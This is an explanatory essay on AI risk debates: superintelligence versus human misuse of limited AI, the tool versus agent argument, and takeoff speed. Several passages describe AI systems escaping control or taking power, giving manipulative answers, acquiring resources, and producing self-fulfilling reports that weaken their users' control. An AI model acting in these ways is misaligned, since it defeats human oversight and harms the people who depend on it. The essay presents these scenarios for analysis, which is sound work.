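# Whether the first decisive AI will be a superintelligence or a limited system that people use to seize power or weapons

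## What are the two pictures of the first decisive AI system?

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which kind of AI system will first be able to determine who holds power in the world. Some expect a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which pursues its own aims. The main danger in this superintelligence picture is that nobody controls the system. Others expect a more limited system that doesn't rule anyone itself but that people can use to seize a government or a stock of weapons. In this misuse picture, the danger comes from the aims of whoever controls the system.

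The superintelligence picture usually starts with a company that trains an AI to do AI research. The AI helps to build a better successor, the successor does the same with less human help, and after several rounds the company owns a system that none of its staff can understand. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building such systems, writes that they could run hundreds of times faster than people and could replace whole companies and nations. He sees no meaningful way for humans to stay in charge of one, and thinks that either people would hand it power or it would take power itself.

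In the misuse picture, the first decisive AI can be a limited system. It might be a program that only gets a dozen people past the safeguards on an arsenal, or one that answers the question "how do I become powerful?" with a workable plan and then waits for the next question. Neither program has goals of its own, and its owner can switch it off. In an email exchange about the second kind of program (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn that he worried more about a human using it to gain control of the world than about somebody giving it a senseless goal.

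Misuse is harm that people intentionally do with AI's help. Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early overview from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), considers both the risk that people might turn the technology into a weapon or a means of social control and the risk that someone might create an extremely powerful agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests. The foundation's staff thought that the organisations most active in the field had analysed military and political uses less than loss of control, though these uses seemed potentially as important.

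"Decisive" is short for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to dominate the world. A major strategic advantage is easier to reach because the lead only has to be large enough to cause a catastrophe. Whether the arsenal program is decisive depends on the arsenal and on whether governments would give way to the people holding it.

Great ability alone does not make a system decisive. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) illustrates this with AlphaZero, which DeepMind revealed in 2017. In less than a day of training, AlphaZero learned to crush Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion. The paper judges that it would beat all the world's grandmasters working together, but little else in the world changed. The domain matters because, as Turchin and Denkenberger observe in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with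 Artificial Intelligence*, a system that is superhuman in one area becomes extremely dangerous if strength in that area can hurt people.

### Four questions inside the two pictures

Each picture combines answers to four separate questions: how broad the system's abilities are, whether it acts or only advises, whether it improves itself, and whose aims it serves.

Narrow AI performs well in one domain, perhaps better than any human, and poorly or not at all elsewhere. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can be used for many kinds of task, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than the most capable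 scientists, as superhuman at a single task. The paper also describes a clear trend towards general-purpose systems. If that trend holds, the limited system in the misuse picture is more likely to be a general-purpose model with a dangerous skill than a program written for that purpose.

That would make it harder to predict. Aguirre points out that a top chess program makes moves no human could foresee but only plays chess, whereas OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 to generate text and got abilities its trainers had not predicted. Someone who builds a narrow program for a dangerous domain knows what that domain is, but the developer of a general-purpose model may have to discover its dangerous abilities by testing it, or after release.

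The difference between acting and advising is smaller than it looks. Tool AI reports answers or plans and leaves the action to its user, while an agent takes actions itself in pursuit of a goal. Open Philanthropy breaks an agent's work into steps: the agent identifies possible actions, uses a model of the world to estimate what each would lead to, scores the results, and selects an action with a high score. Tool AI has to do all of this too if it is to give good advice. It only stops before carrying out the action, which a human or another program can then do.

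Self-improvement mostly affects the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would most likely come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress accelerates as a result. There is a middle case here too, which Turchin and Denkenberger call "seed AI", a system in the earliest stages of improving itself, probably with help from its human creators.

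Aguirre describes a range of AI systems from "obedient" ones, which do what their user wants, to "sovereign" ones, which follow their own goals and constraints. In between is a system that mostly obeys but refuses to break the law or harm others. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification has a separate place for AI that malevolent people have successfully aligned with themselves, and making a system more obedient does not protect against that danger. Whose aims a system serves can also change after release. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer no longer decides who gives it orders.

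Four cases show how differently the answers can fall.

| Case | How broad? | Acts or advises? | Improves itself? | Whose aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess or protein-folding program | One domain | Advises: it outputs a move or a structure | Not beyond training at its one task | Its user's |
| Adviser to a would-be dictator | Planning at least, perhaps much more | Advises; the dictator acts | Not necessarily | The dictator's |
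| Present-day frontier model | Broad but uneven | Either, depending on how people deploy it | Partly: it helps people with AI research | Mostly its user's, within limits that its developer tries to set |
| Self-directed superintelligence | Nearly all cognitive tasks | Acts | Yes, in the usual account | Its own |

The table leaves out some combinations. A superintelligence that obeyed one general would have the abilities in the bottom row but would serve one person, like the dictator's adviser. Turchin and Denkenberger also discuss computer viruses containing some narrow AI, which a state might create to attack one enemy and which might then spread to the rest of the world by accident. Such a virus would have limited abilities, but nobody would control it. A system's abilities therefore don't by themselves determine whether people control it, although many people, including Aguirre, would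 argue that a superintelligence would be uncontrolled.

The four answers are not wholly independent. Aguirre expects autonomy and sovereignty to go together, and sees a tension in the concept of an obedient autonomous agent. If he is right, giving a system more freedom to act also tends to weaken its user's control, so the misuse picture becomes less stable as users delegate more. Still, the full superintelligence picture requires several properties to appear together in one system, which was the basis of Karnofsky's doubts in 2011. He found it hard to imagine an all-domain, self-improving and autonomous AI appearing before some human team with lesser tools had made the whole problem obsolete.

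### What "first" can mean

"The first decisive system" could mean the first one built, the first one used, or the first one to cause an irreversible change, and these may be different systems.

A company could finish a superintelligence and keep it disconnected while engineers test it. Turchin and Denkenberger use the term "jailed AI" for a system that has turned against its creators but has not yet escaped them. Meanwhile, a junta elsewhere could finish a much weaker system, put it to work the same week and permanently take over a country. The company would have built its system first, but the junta's would be the first to be used and to change anything. A limited system could also go unused. One capable of opening an arsenal might sit on a server for years without having a decisive effect, because the people with access to it are decent or never think to use it that way.

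Irreversibility needs its own definition because most seizures of power in history did not last. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines a change as irreversible if it has long-lasting effects, if revoking it would be impossible or extremely costly, and if it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. The paper uses the term "practically" irreversible because nobody can be very sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Electricity passes this test because eliminating it now would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons also pass, since their invention changed how great powers weigh war with each other and the knowledge of how to build them remains.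 A coup that the next uprising could overturn would fail, however capable the AI behind it, but the same coup might pass if it were followed by surveillance good enough to prevent any uprising.

A change may become irreversible before anyone notices it. Muehlhauser draws a similar distinction about forecasts in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, where he says that AI might more or less lock in an enormous impact by a certain date without the world having felt it by then. So a superintelligence could be the first system to determine the future even if people notice the effects of a cruder system first.

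### Decisive without being transformative

Forecasts in this field often concern neither superintelligence nor weapons but "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. He also gave a more detailed definition, under which a system qualifies in any of three ways:

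- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that drives such a transition.
- It can do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of total wages (as of 2016), unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

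A transformative system in this sense need not be superintelligent. Karnofsky said it could have its impact by outperforming humans in only a few domains. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term because less capable systems might pose different risks that still deserve attention.

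The arsenal program shows that a system can also be decisive without being transformative. It does no scientific research and replaces no workers, so it could qualify as transformative only in the third way, by driving a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or the two world wars. A small group could therefore use AI to capture weapons and start a war as terrible as any in the twentieth century, and the result would not count as transformative by his measures. It presumably would count if the group went on to rule the world permanently.

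Whether the arsenal program counts as transformative AI depends on the definition. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, required that AI replace humans in at least half of economically useful work, which excludes the program. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected several earlier definitions, including one by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance. His definition requires only the potential to bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and the arsenal program could easily meet it. Readers therefore learn little about the misuse picture from an expert forecast of when transformative AI will arrive unless they know which definition the experts used.

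Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to fix this by dividing the term into three grades. All three require the potential for practically irreversible change, but they differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. "Narrowly transformative AI" changes mainly one domain or sector, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative AI" changes most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. "Radically transformative AI" matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so it is close to what Karnofsky called simply "transformative."

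The misuse picture fits only in the lowest grade, which they thought wider use of AI that already existed, for surveillance or autonomous weapons, could plausibly reach. The fit is imperfect because, for practical reasons, they considered only cases in which breadth and extremity rise together, and an AI that opened an arsenal might do something very narrow with very extreme consequences. They concede a similar point, that surveillance could lead to durable authoritarianism, or autonomous weapons to an unprecedented great-power war, and that the effects would then spread far beyond one sector.

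They also leave open whether the lower grades must come before the higher ones. Nuclear weapons did not lead, at least directly, to more broadly transformative technologies, and a sudden advance might have radical effects without smaller ones beforehand as a warning. If narrowly transformative AI comes first and people survive it, they have a chance to learn from it that they would not have if AI went straight to superintelligence.

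### One system, many systems or a technology

Both pictures assume that a single AI system will be decisive. Dafoe distinguishes three perspectives on advanced AI, and only the superintelligence perspective fits that assumption well. In it, the challenge is one agent, or a few, with abilities vastly beyond human ones. Dafoe finds this perspective most illuminating if takeoff is fast. In the ecology perspective, the world contains many different AI systems, some agents and others more like services or corporations. These systems, alone or working with people, might exceed what humans could otherwise do in strategically important tasks. In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, and fairly mundane uses of it can make repression easier, shift military power between states or weaken nuclear deterrence.

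The misuse picture combines elements of all of them. Like the superintelligence perspective, it has a single dramatic turning point, but its limited systems would fit the ecology perspective, and the people who use them have motives familiar from the history of earlier military technologies. Dafoe does not treat the perspectives as rivals. Someone worried mainly about superintelligence might still study AI as a general-purpose technology to learn what the world would be like when superintelligence arrived.

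The danger lies in different places under the three perspectives. The more weight one gives to a superintelligence that improves itself rapidly and soon, the more sense it makes to focus on the few groups likely to build it. On the other two perspectives, the danger is spread over many more actors. Some of it is what Dafoe calls structural risk, where technology changes everyone's incentives and no one person's malice or carelessness explains the harm. Many separate deployments can shift the balance of power in this way, so it might be impossible to name the system responsible even if AI had clearly determined who ruled.

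## How did the disagreement begin?

An early and unusually detailed record of this disagreement dates from the spring of 2011, when Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about the value of the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its staff wanted to work out how to build "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit reasonably well with what people want, before anyone built a machine far more intelligent than humans. Tallinn supported the institute, and Karnofsky doubted that its work would be useful. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined their phone call on 10 May, and Karnofsky and Tallinn then exchanged emails until 24 June.

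Karnofsky's doubt started from his expectation that, in any given field, a person working with a computer would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. He thought such teams studying intelligence would soon have better tools than the institute and would make its research obsolete. He also saw a good chance that when very powerful technology was developed, some human with a computer would gain control of it. This is a basic version of the misuse scenario, but Karnofsky raised it mainly as one of several ways the institute's work could become irrelevant, so he didn't need to show that misuse was the most likely future.

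Tallinn agreed that all this was possible but said there was still a double-digit probability of a fast takeoff this century. He compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what anyone expected, and the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. His leading guess was that ideas like friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply at all to what happened. Tallinn answered that intelligence had already disrupted the planet over the last 100,000 years, so he found it hard to imagine that machines as far above humans as humans are above insects would leave the world as it was. That is a good reason to expect such machines to matter, but it does not show whether they would act for themselves or for an owner.

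### The "Google Maps AGI"

Tallinn considered every fast takeoff dangerous because people would have no time to correct its course. Karnofsky replied that a fast takeoff could simply produce a very good adviser. He pointed out that once people had worked out how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers surpassed humans at it practically overnight, without rewriting their own code. He argued that if people came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, they could program that too.

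Karnofsky called the result the "Google Maps AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that matches or exceeds humans across all domains. Google Maps takes a destination, suggests a route and leaves the driving to its user. Karnofsky's program would take any goal, suggest a plan and leave the user to carry it out.

On 18 May he wrote the program out in a few lines of pseudocode, which is informal code for human readers. Suppose that a general asks it how to become president. It would then go through these steps:

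1. Turn the general's request into a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score for how well it fits what he wants.
2. Take an action from a list of possible actions, such as standing in the next election.
3. Predict what would happen if he took that action, using a fixed body of data larger than any human could process.
4. Score the predicted outcome with the utility function.
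5. If the score is the highest so far, remember this action as the leading one.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other action on the list.
7. Report the leading action to the general, broken into its parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Let *A* be the list of actions, *D* the data, *P(a, D)* the predicted outcome of action *a*, and *U* the utility function. The program finds the action *a* in *A* for which *U(P(a, D))* is highest and displays it without carrying it out.

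Karnofsky thought that only the program's prediction step would have to go beyond what humans and computers could already do. He pictured this step as using a copy of the human method of prediction, with better hardware and more data. When he asked Tallinn which part of the program worried him, Tallinn named that step, and later called it a rug under which Karnofsky had swept every potential problem.

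### Three claims about its owner

Karnofsky agreed that such a program would be enormously dangerous, but he thought the danger came from its user. He thought the program would be safe if the user had good intentions and, in particular, was willing to let other people put checks on him, but that a greedy or malicious user would get whatever he wanted. Karnofsky therefore worried more about a human using the program to gain control of the world than about the system acting on its own.

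The claim depends on two premises, that the system does nothing except report and that somebody dangerous will get hold of it. Either could be true without the other. A program might reliably stay an adviser and only ever have decent users, or it might escape its limits while serving a tyrant.

Karnofsky also claimed that the program could design superweapons before it could usefully rewrite itself. One of his two reasons was technical. Evolution had shaped how humans predict through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and the program would have no such history to learn from. It might be able to design weapons and cure diseases without being able to identify changes to its own code that would improve its predictions in every domain.

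Karnofsky's other reason was that an owner who wanted power would ask the program for weapons straight away. If it couldn't deliver them yet, the owner might let it modify itself, but only until it produced a plan that was fast and reliable enough. Karnofsky thought the owner would be least willing to let it change beyond recognition and act in the world by itself.

Tallinn disputed the technical reason. He argued that human cognition probably has a lot of room for improvement because it is a recent product of evolution. He added that brains are made of unsuitable materials, and that evolution selected for the survival of genes rather than good thinking. A mind with different abilities, such as following very long chains of inference, would probably find easy improvements that humans had missed. Karnofsky accepted some of this. By 21 June he thought there was a substantial probability that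 a general AI could improve its own prediction method, and also a substantial probability that it couldn't, at least not efficiently.

Despite that concession, the owner's priorities could still produce the same order of events. Karnofsky said that even if the program could improve itself, he might be afraid to let it and might develop weapons directly. His claim can still hold without its technical premise, but it then becomes a prediction about what an ambitious person would do in the first few days.

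He also supported the technical premise with the history of chess programs, which he understood to have become superhuman because people wrote the right algorithm and ran it on fast machines. AlphaZero has since weakened that example, because it learned chess by playing against itself. But it only partly supports Tallinn. The rules of chess provide a complete simulation of the game, and Karnofsky had already allowed that a program could learn by trial and error in such a setting. He argued that nobody has a comparable simulation of the real world.

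His remaining claim was that the first reckless and unethical person to turn on such a program would probably win, whether or not the program modified itself. A one-day lead could be decisive, because the owner could quickly develop superweapons and then stop others from building their own AI. In a later email, he spoke of a head start of at least a week.

This is the weakest of the three claims because it depends on several more conditions. The owner must be able to carry out the plan with the people and money he has, he must finish before anyone reacts, and the weapons must make others obey him. Karnofsky himself observed that a program that could only send packets of data over a network might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. The same limit applies to an owner without funds or followers, however good the AI's advice is.

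### Tallinn's replies

Tallinn's main reply was that the adviser would become an agent. Someone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked it for the best next step towards a measurable goal and then carried out that step. A bug might have the same effect. Prediction, the complicated part of an agent, would already exist, and the rest would be a short loop.

Karnofsky granted that this was probably right, but argued that people wouldn't do it. Connecting Google Maps to the car so that it drove itself was, he wrote, "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". But the person he feared most was reckless and unethical. His scenario therefore requires an owner who is willing to conquer the world but careful never to delegate too much to the machine, while Tallinn's requires only one owner who is careless or in a hurry. An unscrupulous but careful owner could exist,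 and Karnofsky argued that anyone greedy who knew the institute's warnings would have a selfish reason for caution.

Tallinn also expected competition to make owners hurry. If several groups had such programs, each would want to improve its predictions, sabotage the others and cut the time its program spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist, especially towards sabotage, but considered it irrelevant because the first reckless owner would win before a race developed. His dismissal of competition therefore depends on a day's lead being enough to win. If it isn't, rival owners have a reason to hand over control by turning their advisers into agents, so that they can keep up.

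Tallinn agreed that somebody could use a program that only gave advice to take over the world, but he thought it would be hard to do so without accidentally destroying the world through a bug or an ambiguous question. An attempt at misuse could therefore end in the kind of accident the institute feared. Karnofsky thought ambiguous wishes were a problem for machines built to bring about an outcome, but much less so for a program whose user could look at the plan, add constraints and ask again.

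Tallinn argued that for an owner who didn't care about safety, the easiest gain would come from asking the program to improve its own code. Software teams are always looking for programming talent, and programmers already use compilers, the programs that translate source code for machines, to compile the compilers' own code. An intelligence explosion could also begin if the program wrote a different AI instead of rewriting itself.

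Karnofsky expected developers to ask the AI for suggestions and consider them before making any change, as a driver considers a suggested route. Both men therefore expected developers to use an early general AI to build a better one, but they disagreed about how closely humans would supervise the process.

On 13 June, Tallinn gave a different reply to the idea of a weapon-designing program that couldn't improve itself. He wrote that it would effectively be a narrow AI, which would leave its owners exposed to attacks in the domains it didn't cover. He also doubted that someone could predict a world full of intelligent people without being able to do something as simple as programming. He knew many people, himself included, who were good at programming and bad at prediction.

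Tallinn then gave a "nontrivial but significantly below 50%" probability that narrow AI would prevent general AI. He was considering whether people with narrow AI would become powerful enough to delay or block general AI, for example through an all-controlling world government. His estimate doesn't cover all misuse, because a group that seized one country, or caused a catastrophe with captured weapons, might not affect AI research elsewhere. Someone could accept his estimate and still think misuse would likely come first.

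### A general system that only gives advice

On 15 June Karnofsky denied that his program had to be narrow. He wrote that it could be fully general, as long as its owner gained more by asking it directly for what he wanted than by asking it to improve itself. On 21 June Tallinn conceded this point and proposed a new definition, under which the program could perform every intellectual task, including programming itself, better than the best human teams.

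A machine like that covers every domain, so Tallinn's warning about uncovered domains no longer applies to it. But that also makes it a superintelligence rather than a limited system, even though, unlike a self-directed superintelligence, it acts only through its user.

The emails contain two scenarios that are easy to confuse. In one, humans use narrow AIs to gain power or transform research before general AI exists. Karnofsky considered it overwhelmingly likely that teams using narrow AIs in this way would make the institute's work irrelevant one way or another. They might do so peacefully, for instance with a specialised "philosopher AI" that solved the institute's problems. In the other scenario, which includes the Google Maps AGI, general AI arrives too suddenly for people to use narrow AIs this way first. Karnofsky thought the Google Maps AGI would account for most cases of general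 AI, but that these cases made up a relatively small part of the possible futures. He also saw a very strong possibility, much as Amodei had on the call, that the whole framework was wrong.

Tallinn wanted to settle the dispute by putting numbers on the Google Maps AGI. On 24 June he summarised Karnofsky as believing, with 99% confidence or more, that three things were true together (barring disruptive events):

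- The first AGI will be an adviser of this kind.
- It will have no side effects, such as acquiring more computing resources or giving manipulative answers.
- Nobody will use it to create an AGI of another kind.

Tallinn gave the combination less than a 10% chance only because it had so many parts, and probably less than 1% once he considered other evidence. Karnofsky replied that the summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

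Tallinn's objection is based on the fact that three independent conditions each need a probability of about 99.7% for their joint probability to be 99%. These three are not fully independent. The first two both depend on whether programmers can build a powerful predictor that only calculates, so evidence for one is also evidence for the other. The third depends on people and would remain doubtful even if the program worked perfectly.

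Karnofsky also thought the institute's own scenario depended on just as many doubtful conditions. He remarked that anyone can rephrase a prediction to sound like a long list of conditions. Counting conditions therefore doesn't show which scenario is more likely. That depends on how probable each condition is given the ones before it, and the two men mostly had intuitions about those probabilities.

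Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and social science: how to treat uncertainty, and how people would use a particular sort of AI. Tallinn didn't think the disagreement was worth analysing further, since they had found a concrete difference in probability that explained it. Karnofsky's diagnosis fits most of the emails, but not their exchange about side effects, which concerned how a program would work rather than how people would use it. Tallinn had asked what would stop a program from doing harm while it worked on an extremely hard question, if more computing power would help it find the answer. Karnofsky answered that people estimate the consequences of actions all the time without performing them.

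### Tools and agents in 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an essay explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the charity. It generalized from the Google Maps AGI example to distinguish "tool" AI, which only reports its results, from "agent" AI, which also acts on them. Karnofsky thought programmers could build either kind whenever the software calculated the best action in a separate step, as most or all modern software did. For example, Watson, the IBM program that answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its best candidate answers with their scores.

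He drew a stronger conclusion about safety than he had the year before. A tool has no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user, who could inspect its reasoning and experiment with it. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome from an agent above 90%, even if the best available team had designed its goals and 100 relevant experts had checked them.

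The comparison is about misalignment. It doesn't show that a tool is safer in the hands of someone who wants to do harm, and such misuse had been Karnofsky's own main worry in 2011. A later essay against relying on tools, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists among their problems that even a safe and successfully contained tool can be misused.

Karnofsky did discuss misuse in the essay, when he answered the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He wrote that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and would be unlikely to use the institute's theory of friendliness. He thought the right response would be security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents. He was arguing against the institute's research programme, but he conceded that the least careful builder might be the one who chooses between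 tool and agent.

Readers made the same point that month in a discussion thread, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. One commenter listed machines that people already trusted to act, such as autopilots and stock-trading programs, and argued that speed and ability would lead people to delegate more. Another thought humans would inevitably build agents once they could, as they had built the atomic bomb. Someone objected that nobody appears to have built the most extreme nuclear weapons imagined, but added that building an agent would take much less infrastructure and political will once computers were powerful enough.

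In June, the institute's best-known researcher, Yudkowsky (2012), argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the pseudocode left out the hard parts. No program can examine every possible action, and even Google Maps doesn't examine every possible route. A program has to search selectively, so its answer depends on which plans its search method finds easily as well as on what the user wants.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show what a powerful search would involve. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. People had to study the structure of the problem and write software that used a better method, because running the brain's ordinary planning method faster could not have produced those solutions. A machine that planned better than humanity would also need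 to do original computer science.

This is a serious objection to Karnofsky's claim that weapons would come before self-improvement. If designing a new weapon takes research of that kind, a program that can do it can probably also invent algorithms, including some that might be useful to itself. But the objection doesn't show which would come first. As Yudkowsky noted, the humans who solved the cube didn't modify themselves to do it, and a better method for one puzzle isn't necessarily a better method for predicting everything.

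He also found problems in the final step, the report. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If the program chose its reports to make the user's beliefs accurate, it might select self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a warning that a bank will fail can cause the rush of withdrawals that ruins it. A dictator who couldn't check the program's reasoning would have to trust it, and would have less control over the program than he appeared to have.

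Yudkowsky also disputed that most software gives advice. Computers allocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders, all without human approval. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they interact with. This undermines Karnofsky's argument that people should expect tools by default, though it doesn't show that a tool AI would be impossible to build.

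In the comments, Karnofsky tried to state his proposal more precisely using AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about it. Humans would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry out the plan by other means.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not serve as the basis for this. AIXI considers every possible program that might predict its sensory inputs, and those programs can represent the world in any way, so its designers wouldn't know what its internal calculations referred to. Its goals can only concern its own inputs, and nobody knew how to give it a goal in the outside world. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software developers had repeatedly built understandable interfaces for calculations that no human could follow directly. Neither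 accepted the other's analogy. Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison, and said that programmers don't arrive at AI by generalising normal software.

### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from doubting work on AI risk to advocating it. He had assumed that experts ignored the institute because they had strong counterarguments, and had guessed that the tool-agent distinction was one of them. He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

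Karnofsky gave more detail in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked in AI and began to suspect that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns but had no concrete reasons to dismiss them. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out and received much more favourable attention than he had expected. He saw no AI researcher criticise it with an argument like his tool-agent argument, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered at all.

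That is indirect evidence, since researchers who hadn't thought about the distinction could hardly have tested it. His technical reason is stronger. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for the results of its actions, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its output. In 2012 he had known that agents might be easier to build and transparency hard to achieve, but had thought both unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools, but with a greater risk that they wouldn't be feasible.

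He revised his view of what people were likely to build, but did not address his worry about the first reckless user. If agents are easier to build than tools, that user may still come first, but is more likely to rely on a machine that acts for itself and that he can't inspect.

By 2023 events had not clearly vindicated either side. In an April discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one contributor called both camps "fairly wrong" because single systems had become more general than the tool camp would have predicted, yet hardly behaved as agents. The contributor still expected that they probably would. That July, in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky discussed how AIs could seize power even if they were no smarter than humans. In this scenario, the AIs have limited abilities, as in the misuse picture,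 but people lose control of them, as in the superintelligence picture.

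## Would AI improve itself before anyone could use it as a weapon?

When Tallinn told Karnofsky that self-improvement would be the easiest gain, he drew on an older argument about timing. If AI takes over AI research early and each improvement brings the next one sooner, limited systems might matter for only a few weeks or months before a superintelligence replaces them. Anyone who wanted to use a limited system as a weapon would have to get hold of it, make a plan and carry it out in that time.

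### From Good to Bostrom

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

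That last step doesn't necessarily follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something that better design can't supply. Good's reasoning also doesn't establish how fast the improvement would be. A machine that needed fifty years to design a slightly better one would fit his premises, and people would have plenty of time to misuse it.

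In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrote itself would improve very quickly. He reasoned that people had accumulated knowledge for thousands of years while their brains stayed much the same, whereas such an AI would be improving its own ability to make improvements. He therefore expected a sharp jump inside a single project, over weeks or hours rather than years. Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, which spread between competitors as they trade and copy each other. He saw little reason to think that one project could find enough of them alone to overtake the rest of the world. Many organisations would own limited systems for a long time if Hanson was right, but on Yudkowsky's view a system might pass through the limited stage before anyone outside the laboratory had heard of it.

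Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a formula that both of them could have used:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort, by people or machines, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Human researchers supply nearly all the effort at first. After the point Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system supplies most of it, so every gain in its ability also increases the effort available for the next.

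The rate of progress then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant while effort grows in proportion to ability, ability grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. If it rises steeply enough, progress slows even though machines are doing all the work.

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Only a fast takeoff clearly rules out people misusing a limited system first. He expected a moderate takeoff to be politically turbulent, because people would have time to see what was happening and try to gain power from it.

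### Christiano's slightly worse machine

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) objected to the idea that the world will stay normal until one project pulls far ahead. He argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so he expected someone to build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. He thought the worse version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as an incredibly intelligent AI would bring.

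Christiano called this a slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his test: world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in the history of the world economy. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

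One difficulty with his argument is that a slightly less capable AI can speed up research much less. Suppose that AI does 90% of the work in a research project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then goes ten times faster. At 99% it goes a hundred times faster, and at 100% people no longer limit its speed. A small gain in ability near the end could therefore cause a large jump in speed, even if ability rose smoothly.

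Yudkowsky also disagreed about the years beforehand, expecting the economy to grow at roughly its usual rate until a sufficiently capable system appeared. But economic output is a poor measure of whether a limited system is dangerous. A program could get its user into an arsenal while world output barely changed. Christiano's point about military capability therefore matters more to the misuse scenario than his economic test does, and it could be right even if the test fails.

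Even if near-superintelligent systems come first, a small group wouldn't necessarily win. If several organisations have these systems, a would-be dictator's opponents probably have them too.

### A model of the feedback loop

Researchers have since tried to work out when the loop would accelerate. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, published by the research organisation Forethought, starts with the classic scenario, in which AI designs better AI software and runs it on the same chips. In the second scenario, AI also improves chip technology, and in the third it expands chip production as well.

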